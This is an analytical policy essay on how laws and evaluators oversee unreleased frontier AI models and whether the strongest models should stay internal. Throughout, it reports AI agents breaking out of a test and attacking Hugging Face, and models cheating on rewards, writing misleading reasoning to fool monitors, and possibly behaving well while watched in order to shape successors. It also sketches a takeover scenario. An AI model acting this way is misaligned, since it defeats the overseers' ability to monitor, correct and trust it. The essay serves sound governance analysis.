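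AISI warned in July that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that spring. By November at least one had done so, according to part of the evidence. OpenAI released Astra, which has Critical hacking abilities, on 3 September, so the same lag would make an equivalent model openly available in March or early April 2027. This is only an extrapolation. Chinese developers might filter more or lose access to the American models they have distilled, or they might catch up sooner.

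A restriction inside an open model's weights can become irrelevant even faster, because users only need to find one other model without it. When Moonshot announced the filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash was already better at hacking by Moonshot's own measurements. Anyone who wanted the missing ability could download DeepSeek's model instead of retraining Moonshot's. Filtering would keep the ability from becoming available only if every developer near the frontier did it for as long as the ability remained dangerous.

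Defenders may have much less time to deal with an individual flaw than the half-year lag suggests. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. An attacker with that model does not have to find the flaw because the fix reveals it, and the defender's remaining time is however long the update takes to arrive.

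## What laws and outside evaluators can see of internal models

Anyone with enough computing power can test a model whose weights are public. Outsiders can test an internal model only if the developer invites them or a law gives them access, and they often do not know the model exists. Rules in California, New York and the European Union cover internal models to some extent, but they require the most detail when a company releases a model.

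### Which event triggers a duty

Product safety law mostly applies once a company sells something. A toy maker may build a dangerous prototype in its workshop, but the toy has to meet safety rules before shops can stock it. Kwon and Casper argue that AI regulation has inherited this approach, along with its assumption that the risks come from use outside the company. This approach doesn't fit internal models, which can do useful work and cause harm before anyone sells them.

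Lawmakers can make a duty start before a model's public release, either at training or at internal use. A duty tied to training is easy to define because developers can count the computing operations in a training run, but officials can learn little from that count about what the model can do. Internal use is closer to the point where a model could do harm, but it is harder to define because a model can go from an experiment by a few researchers to a tool the whole company relies on without any clear moment of deployment.

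The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let the US Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, far more than any of the laws below require. But its ban on non-compliant deployment covers only models that leave the developer's custody, and officials cannot request material from a company they do not know about. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a very capable internal model for years without the government finding out.

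### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first law in the United States on the safety of frontier AI, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has started training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Most of the law's duties on internal use apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

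The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use. This excludes access for employees and access whose main purpose is evaluation. Access for a few selected customers counts as deployment, so Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to its security partners appears to qualify.

When a developer deploys a new model, it must publish a transparency report, and large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Whether or not they deploy a model, large developers must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how they secure unreleased weights. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally".

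The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

Kwon and Casper point out that the law never defines "extensively". Delaney and colleagues add that it sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a company that promises little has little to comply with. A company that breaks its own promises faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The law also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report serious dangers to the authorities. These employees may be the state's best chance of learning something about an internal model that the company did not choose to report.

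Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how narrow this category is. Most of the definition requires death, injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, with "catastrophic" meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Nothing suggests that the attack came close. It could still qualify if a model deceived OpenAI to get around controls, in a way that demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to produce it doesn't count, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the attack qualified. If it did, OpenAI had until 3 August to report it, 15 days after the alert that started its investigation. Hugging Face had announced the breach on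 16 July.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers do not have to comply with the act until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has provisions on internal use that are nearly identical to California's, and it also leaves "extensively" undefined. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A company that wants to report less often than every three months needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to inform the state. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

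New York also requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew every two years. This solves part of the problem with the federal bill, because officials will know which companies to ask. The register lists the company, its owners and its contacts, but not its models. The most important difference may be that the office can write new rules, including additional reporting requirements, without waiting for the legislature. However, Kwon and Casper note that the act has no equivalent of California's whistleblower protection.

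### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission can enforce these rules from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

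Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". Signatories agree to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They must consider whether a model could automate AI research, and protect against insiders and models that try to copy themselves out of the company.

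The most detailed document is the Model Report. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that a company must give it to the Commission's AI Office before placing a model on the market. Delaney and colleagues note that it must describe how the company has used the model so far, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This requirement is more specific than anything in the American laws, but the AI Office gets the report only when the company is about to release the model. For a model that the company keeps internal, Kwon and Casper find that officials mainly get the company's general safety framework.

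The Act also imposes a duty that starts with training. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the computing threshold for systemic risk. A company that never intends to sell the model could dispute whether it is a "provider".

It is unclear whether the Act covers purely internal use. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market if the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal models that do real work. But the same recital excludes purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A coding model that writes a company's products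 looks essential to me, while one that only runs experiments is a harder case. A company that uses the model only in its San Francisco offices can also argue that it has not put anything into service in the EU.

### Six weeks inside the company

The table assumes that a large developer gives a new model to its staff on day 0 and releases it on day 42. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before its announcement. The table also assumes that the New York law is in force, and that the developer has signed the EU Code and sells the model in Europe.

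| Time | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| During training | The company's published framework applies in general terms | Notice to the Commission about the computing threshold |
| Day 0: staff start using the model | Internal review if the use is "extensive", but no report | Internal risk assessment, but no report |
| Days 1 to 41 | Possibly a confidential quarterly summary | No regular report |
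| A qualifying incident on day 10 | Report due by day 13 in New York and day 25 in California | Report due by day 12 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or day 15 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Day 42: release | Public transparency report | Model Report due before release |
| By about day 91 | First quarterly summary, if none has been due yet | Updated Model Report if the model's capabilities have changed materially |

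If staff get the model at a random point in a 91-day reporting cycle, there is a 46% chance that a quarterly summary falls due during the six weeks. Even then, the summary covers whatever assessments the company has made and does not have to name the model. The authorities are more likely to learn of the model before release through an accident than through a regular report, provided that the company notices the accident and decides that it qualifies for reporting.

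The public learns nothing until day 42, and the transparency report need not include how long employees had already used the model. Outsiders know when Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview because the company chose to put the date in its system card.

If the company decides on day 42 to keep the model internal, the transparency report never comes due, and the Model Report probably doesn't either. The quarterly summaries continue, but they go to only one or two state offices and stay confidential.

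### The federal government's voluntary framework

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer can ask whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this with the help of a classified benchmark. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

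In the six-week example, if the company releases the model to partners on day 42, officials could start using it on day 12 at the earliest. Using the model is much better than reading a summary. But the benchmark covers only hacking, and if a company never plans to share a model with partners, there is no release date to count back 30 days from.

The order states that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. No published rule required OpenAI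 to wait those 12 days, but the company had just seen Anthropic withdraw its models. Conner (2026) calls the outcome a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in Lawfare, and in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Conner argues that no single step created a licensing regime but that the steps together amount to one.

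The Center for American Progress is a think tank that often opposes the administration. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, made much the same argument in June.

Conner considers the export controls a stark contradiction of the order. They may not contradict it legally, because the disclaimer limits only what that section of the order authorises, and the Commerce Department acted under other powers. That distinction is little comfort to a company deciding whether to refuse a request. I think "licensing" fairly describes the pressure on companies, but an ordinary licensing system would also give them published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting a private model.

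The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but had not published it when Conner wrote in October. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the tests classified but publishing a capability or computing threshold, so that developers know whether the government will review their models. Officials may be learning more about unreleased models without telling the public much about how they use that access.

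### What outside evaluators can test

The state laws give independent evaluators no right of access. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and, when it releases a model, report how much those parties were involved. A company that used no third parties could comply by reporting that.

When access is voluntary, the developer decides each time whether to grant it. Anthropic reportedly decided not to give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, although the institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before that model's launch in June. Conner lists the unpublished US framework as another possible obstacle, because nobody outside the process knows whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

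Better reports would help people who cannot test the model themselves. In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues proposed a single report that would meet legal requirements in California, New York and the EU. A company would write one whenever it deployed a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, so in the six-week example it would be due around day 0. The report would examine the means, motive and opportunity for both misbehaviour by the model and misuse by insiders.

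For a model that might sabotage research, the evidence on means would include its scores on AI research tasks and its ability to reason covertly. Evidence on motive would include records of actual misconduct and tests that tempt the model to misbehave when it seems unobserved. For opportunity, the company would list the systems the model can reach and explain how it monitors them. The section on insiders would go to regulators confidentially, because describing the company's defences could help someone defeat them.

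This would fix the worst problem with timing. But the template deliberately leaves out honest mistakes, such as faulty code from a model that was not up to the task, so a regulator that adopted it would need to add them. Companies would also still be reporting on themselves, and Kwon and Casper note that neither state has an independent way to check what companies submit.

American nuclear regulation does not have this weakness, because federal inspectors work at the plants and can see monitoring data in real time. The embedded assessments that METR and others will carry out inside OpenAI are a voluntary step in the same direction, though how much they reveal will depend on their terms.

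The assessors need to be able to run the models, including ones the company does not plan to release, such as the main research model in the July attack, which METR could not run. They also need to be present from day 0, so that they can ask why a model needs access to the company's training code before it gets that access, instead of only studying an incident afterward.

Publication of assessors' findings is harder to arrange. If assessors report only to the company, the public is no better informed, but a company that cannot stop them from publishing its secrets will probably show them less. California's redaction rule could be a reasonable template. It lets a company remove sensitive details but requires it to describe what kind of information it removed and why. The assessors' independence also depends on who pays them and who can end the arrangement. A company that pays its assessors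 and can dismiss them may never need to censor a report, because assessors who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their findings.

### Amodei's proposed waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a November plan from Anthropic's chief executive, proposes making some of this compulsory. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait of this kind on itself, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

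Unlike the existing laws, the waiting period would directly regulate a particular internal use. But if the wait began on day 0 of the six-week example, customers would get the model between 18 and 48 days before its developer could use it to build a successor. Those customers might include rival companies, which could use the model for their own AI research. Unless the rule also covered them, the developer would have a reason to postpone the release.

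Someone would also have to define "much stronger". Because internal models can change continuously, a company could avoid the wait by upgrading its research model in small steps. One answer is to compare each new version with the last one that went through a waiting period, rather than with its immediate predecessor. Evaluators inside the company would probably have to make that comparison, because nobody outside could tell which version the researchers were using.

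The plan has met considerable opposition. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it should control, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. Karpf (2026) had raised the objection before the November plan, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay in September. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected that Anthropic was winning the competition its chief executive wanted to write the rules for, and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

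The waiting period would most hurt the company with the strongest model, which in November was arguably Anthropic, so it is not an obvious case of capture. But a leader can also benefit from a rule that slows everyone down if its rivals would otherwise catch up. Karpf notes that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. Their support makes it less likely that the plan was aimed at them, though large companies can share an interest in rules that newcomers can't afford.

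Karpf's objection would be stronger against a law that applied to small developers, or that let the leading companies choose their own evaluators and define "much stronger" themselves. If Congress adopted a waiting period, it could answer much of the objection by having an independent agency choose the evaluators and define the term.

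## Whether the strongest models should stay inside

On 24 November 2026, six days before Amodei published that plan, Axios reported that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop selling their best models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the discussions, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. One proposal was to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some insiders wanted to stop training new ones.

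### What Axios established

The report is good evidence that the debate exists, since it has many sources and neither company denied it in its reply, but it is weaker evidence about the models. The sources are anonymous, and some work outside the two companies. Mills gives no test results, no count of the worried employees, and no example of a model that either company has decided to keep inside permanently because of its dangers. Readers have to take the sources' word that the unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones, that researchers struggle to contain them in tests, and that some of them write misleading accounts of their reasoning to satisfy monitors.

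Some of this fits what the companies had already published. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July, and in August Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used the model "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that it was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. But Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never meant to sell, so the fact that it stayed internal is little evidence of how dangerous it is. It is more worrying that Anthropic said it was less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

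OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, which leaves open whether the strongest models should stay internal. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed with the main objection to internal-only models, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson added that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security.

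### The case for keeping them inside

The case for keeping the strongest models inside starts from the claim that safeguards on a public version will fail once models are capable enough. Mills gives two reasons. More capable models get better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, including getting around guardrails. Monitors used to catch some of this by reading a model's written reasoning, but the newest models show less of their reasoning. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

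These are reasons to distrust the model wherever it runs. If it can fool the monitors on a public service, it can probably fool them in the company's own data centre, where it may have access to the code that trains its successor. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this point in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), a reply to the Axios report. He argues that a company that doesn't trust a model enough to sell it should trust it even less to build the next one, which will be able to do everything the current model can and more.

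Patel also goes too far in claiming that the problems a company must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor. A perfectly obedient model might help design a pathogen for anyone who phrased the request cleverly enough. It would be dangerous to sell, because some customers would keep trying until they found the right phrasing, but fairly safe among a hundred vetted researchers who never ask. So keeping a model inside is a sensible response to misuse by strangers, but it is a poor response to a model that its own developers can't control, and most of the worries in the Axios report are about control.

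The case for internal-only models also assumes that use by a few trained employees is easier to oversee than use by the public. In principle it is, since the company knows who the employees are. Stix and colleagues recommend further controls that nobody could impose on millions of customers: access tiers based on what each person needs, a board to approve internal deployments, and emergency plans agreed with governments.

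In practice, internal use is extensive and involves many people. Coding agents at OpenAI already run for more hours than its researchers work. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, roughly a third of all Claude use is Anthropic's own, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. The figure is an investor's, not Anthropic's, but even half that share would make the company one of the heaviest users of its own product. The premise would hold if a company limited its best model to a few dozen people who only studied it, but the company would then give up most of what makes the model worth having, while competitors used theirs freely.

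Finally, the public has to benefit from a model it can't use. Mills describes the idea that companies could keep the general model inside and offer products for particular fields, such as science, mathematics and business work. Mathematics is the best example, because outsiders can check the proofs. (Mills writes that the Claude behind the Riemann proof was an unreleased research version, which earlier coverage had left unclear.) Few other results are so easy to check. If a company announces that its model has found a promising drug, years of trials follow, and outside chemists can't ask the model what else it considered. The company also chooses which problems the model works on.

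Companies that keep their strongest models inside could still serve the public by selling weaker ones. One participant in the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep their largest models and distil them into cheaper ones for customers. Most people would lose little, since fixing a spreadsheet does not require a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis. For everyday benefits, this is probably the strongest argument for keeping models inside, but outsiders would still know little about what the best models can do.

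### The case against a wide gap

Two sources set out the opposing case but make different recommendations. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that tests just before release come too late, because a powerful model can harm the public while still in the laboratory. Thieves may copy it, an employee may secretly misuse it, or the model may sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. METR points out that researchers who study dangerous pathogens need strict security long before anyone uses the results.

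*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, focuses more on the successors that an internal model helps to build, because its goals influence theirs. In *AI 2027*, the project's scenario, an AI system automates research in late 2027 and builds a successor with goals nobody wanted. By that December, company and government leaders are deferring to the successor, and in 2030 one of its descendants kills off humanity. On this view, the time to intervene is when the first system starts doing research inside the company, long before outsiders can see the disaster.

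Releasing a model does nothing to remove these internal dangers and adds some new ones, so they are a reason to control internal use but not a reason to release. METR draws only that conclusion. It wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, secure the weights before building stronger models, and protect whistleblowers. It would also keep the tests before release. The AI Futures post tentatively goes further and opposes delaying release unless the company also slows its development and internal use.

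The post even counts California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act among the measures that could do harm, because they attach duties to release and so may widen the gap. This argument has some merit, but a transparency report costs little compared with the revenue from a leading model. Export controls that take a product off the market for weeks seem a much better example.

METR and the AI Futures post both argue that secrecy makes it harder for society to respond, but they disagree about the remedy. METR gives the example of an image generator that can produce a convincing photograph of anything. If people know it exists, they can be suitably suspicious of photographs, but if it is secret, whoever controls it can fool them. People don't need to use the model to be suspicious, so METR asks only for responsible disclosure, and accepts that secrecy gives some protection against theft. The AI Futures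 post argues that full public use is valuable for learning what a model can really do, and that release to selected partners misses most of the benefits.

Claude Mythos Preview was a partial test of keeping a strong model inside, because the public knew about it but could not use it. The announcement started a wide public argument about AI and hacking, as METR would hope, but outsiders such as Schneier couldn't check Anthropic's claims. Disclosure without access seems to warn people without letting them judge whether the warning is right.

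The remaining argument is that keeping the strongest models inside could concentrate power. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic in which the leading company uses its models to extend its lead, and may cut back its sales to protect that lead. It could accumulate a lot of economic and political power before anyone noticed. The AI Futures post argues that public release gives many more people the same abilities.

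Release also helps rivals, who can use the model for their own AI research or distil it. The post calls this plausibly the biggest downside, because it speeds up the whole field and shrinks the leader's head start, which might otherwise give it time to work on safety. Anthropic has tried to prevent this with a classifier that blocks work on frontier AI development, and Patel would also allow public models to refuse such work. But these restrictions remove part of the benefit of release. If a company's power comes from its ability to build better AI, it keeps most of that power when its public model cannot help with AI research. Customers would get better tools and a clearer view of how fast the company was moving, but not the means to catch up.

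### Training, using and releasing

A company that has trained a model and decided not to sell it still has to decide whether to use it internally. METR distinguishes the decisions to train, use and sell a model by how easily a company can reverse them. Withdrawing a public model stops outsiders from misusing it, and ending internal use stops the harm from that use. Training is harder to reverse because the weights still exist afterwards, and someone may steal them even if the company never runs the model again.

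This is one reason some people want to restrict training itself. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argued as a private citizen that companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can secure their weights and research secrets. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he warned that China could otherwise steal a superintelligent model while the company was still developing it, and that American companies could then not slow down even if their models were going wrong. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed industry-wide limits on development. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the common measure would be perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text.

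Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. The insiders who want to stop training seem to believe roughly this about the next models, if not about AI in general. Reserving the models for internal use would be an odd compromise for them, because the models would still be running where they could most influence how their successors are built.

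The effect of a slowdown also depends on which of the three activities a company slows. Anthropic delayed a pretraining run by six weeks while its other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research would cause a longer delay if the company kept it up. Lifland estimates that it would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four.

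These numbers come from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty, but the difference between them is believable. Researchers whose next model is late can keep using the ones they have, much as OpenAI's staff moved to other models in August. However, Anthropic said it delayed the run for security, and six extra weeks of security work before the weights exist could be worthwhile even if the delay hardly slows progress.

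### Two labs with the same model

Suppose two labs finish training identical models on the same day and start using them for their own research. Lab A begins selling a hosted version with filters after 30 days, and Lab B never releases its model.

**Misuse.** For the first 30 days, both labs only have to guard against misuse by their own employees. After that, Lab A must also guard against outsiders who want help with crimes, so its model is more likely to cause this kind of harm. But Lab B's restraint only delays the harm until a rival or an open-weight model catches up. In the meantime, defenders get no help from Lab B's model unless the lab uses it to look for flaws in their software.

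Lab A could give defenders the model during its 30 days. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats such a decision as a game between a defender and an attacker. The attack frequency is 0.34 when both get the newest model at once. It is about a quarter lower, at 0.26, when the defender gets the model first and the attacker has to use the previous generation. The paper calibrates the game with a panel of language models, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. Thirty days may also be too short to get the full reduction.

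The answer may also differ by subject. The AI Futures post suggests that biology probably favours attackers more than hacking does, but that refusals in biology do less harm to defenders. Lab A could then sell its model with a strict biology filter and lose little. Overall, the post concludes that delaying release reduces misuse in the near term, has an unclear effect over roughly one to five years, and is probably harmful after that, because new abilities would reach society later and in larger jumps.

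**Theft.** Both labs have had a model worth stealing since training ended. Lab B's is less likely to be stolen, but its theft would probably be worse. Lab A probably runs its model in more data centres, so it has more copies to guard, and others can try to distil the model from its answers. But someone who steals Lab A's weights on day 60 gets an unfiltered version of a model that anyone can rent, while Lab B's weights may provide abilities that aren't available anywhere else. Delaney and colleagues expect internal models to become both less visible and more attractive to thieves as the gap between them and public models widens. Governments would also find it hard to prepare for the consequences if Lab B's weights were stolen. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that outsiders can't easily estimate the harm a stolen model could do when they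 have never been able to assess its capabilities.

**Concentration of power.** How much a 30-day delay matters depends on how quickly the labs improve their models. The table uses invented intervals and assumes that both labs keep the same release policy for every new generation.

| Invented example | New generation every 120 days | New generation every 40 days |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the time that Lab A's customers are one generation behind its staff | 25% | 75% |
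| Unreleased generations at Lab B after one year | 4 | 10 |

If progress is fast enough, even Lab A's customers spend most of their time behind the lab's internal models. Patel makes the same argument about the real companies, whose gap in capability could grow even if the release delay stayed the same number of days. Lab B's policy looks much worse on this measure, but its customers can move to Lab A. Power becomes seriously concentrated when every leading lab behaves like Lab B, or when Lab B is so far ahead that no other product is a substitute.

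Thousands of independent users, researchers and journalists can try Lab A's model and publish what they find. Lab B is accountable mostly to itself, though it sends confidential summaries to state offices and its employees may report problems. Kwon and Casper object that such a company makes consequential decisions about AI "without external accountability", even if everything it later sells is safe.

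But Lab A's users see only the filtered product. They can't watch the model work on its successor with access to the training code, which is probably its riskiest use. Patel proposes that no model should help build its successor until the public has used it for at least 90 days. AdamYedidia found the essay very convincing but was less persuaded that an uneventful public release would be strong evidence that a model is safe to use for AI research. That doubt seems right to me. A model that gives customers no trouble may act differently when it has other powers, and a model that wanted to shape its successor would have good reason to behave well for 90 days. Evaluators with the same access as employees could learn more about Lab B's internal use than the public would learn about Lab A's.

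Under Patel's rule, Lab A could start using the model to build a successor on day 120, and Lab B never could. The rule would remove the main reason to keep a strong model inside. It would also give a lab eager to get on with its research a reason to declare its public safeguards ready too soon, so someone other than the lab would need to judge whether they were ready.

### What the money favours

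Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits before safety. That fear could apply to keeping the best model inside the company as well as to releasing it too early, since a company can make money either way.

Anthropic has reasons to sell its best model. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which reviews the company's filing to sell shares, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash at $131 billion. The cash would cover about a sixth of the commitments, so most of the money has to come from customers or from investors who expect the company to have them. Investors also dislike delays. When the government began limiting releases in June, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the news "hugely bearish" in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios, 2026). The article added that Chinese rivals might not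 face the same limits. A company that holds back its best model also risks losing customers to rivals, including increasingly capable Chinese open models.

On the other side, every chip that serves a customer is unavailable for research. In September OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because Astra was using so much computing power (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). According to an estimate in the leaked investor letter, more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power already goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. Patel adds that a public launch needs classifiers, interfaces, legal work, arrangements with cloud companies and training in skills such as making slides, none of which helps a company improve its next model. If AI starts to replace whole jobs, each launch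 may also bring a political backlash that quiet internal use would avoid.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors in its S-1 filing that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warns in the filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". For now, the need for revenue seems to outweigh the case for keeping the strongest models internal, since Anthropic put a new flagship on sale as recently as November. That could change if a model becomes more valuable for doing AI research than for sale.

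Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views*, half thought companies would keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. The sample is small, and the participants were guessing about companies' future behaviour. But if companies do keep these models internal, a company could withhold its best model purely to stay ahead and describe the decision as caution, and outsiders would have little way to know the real reason.
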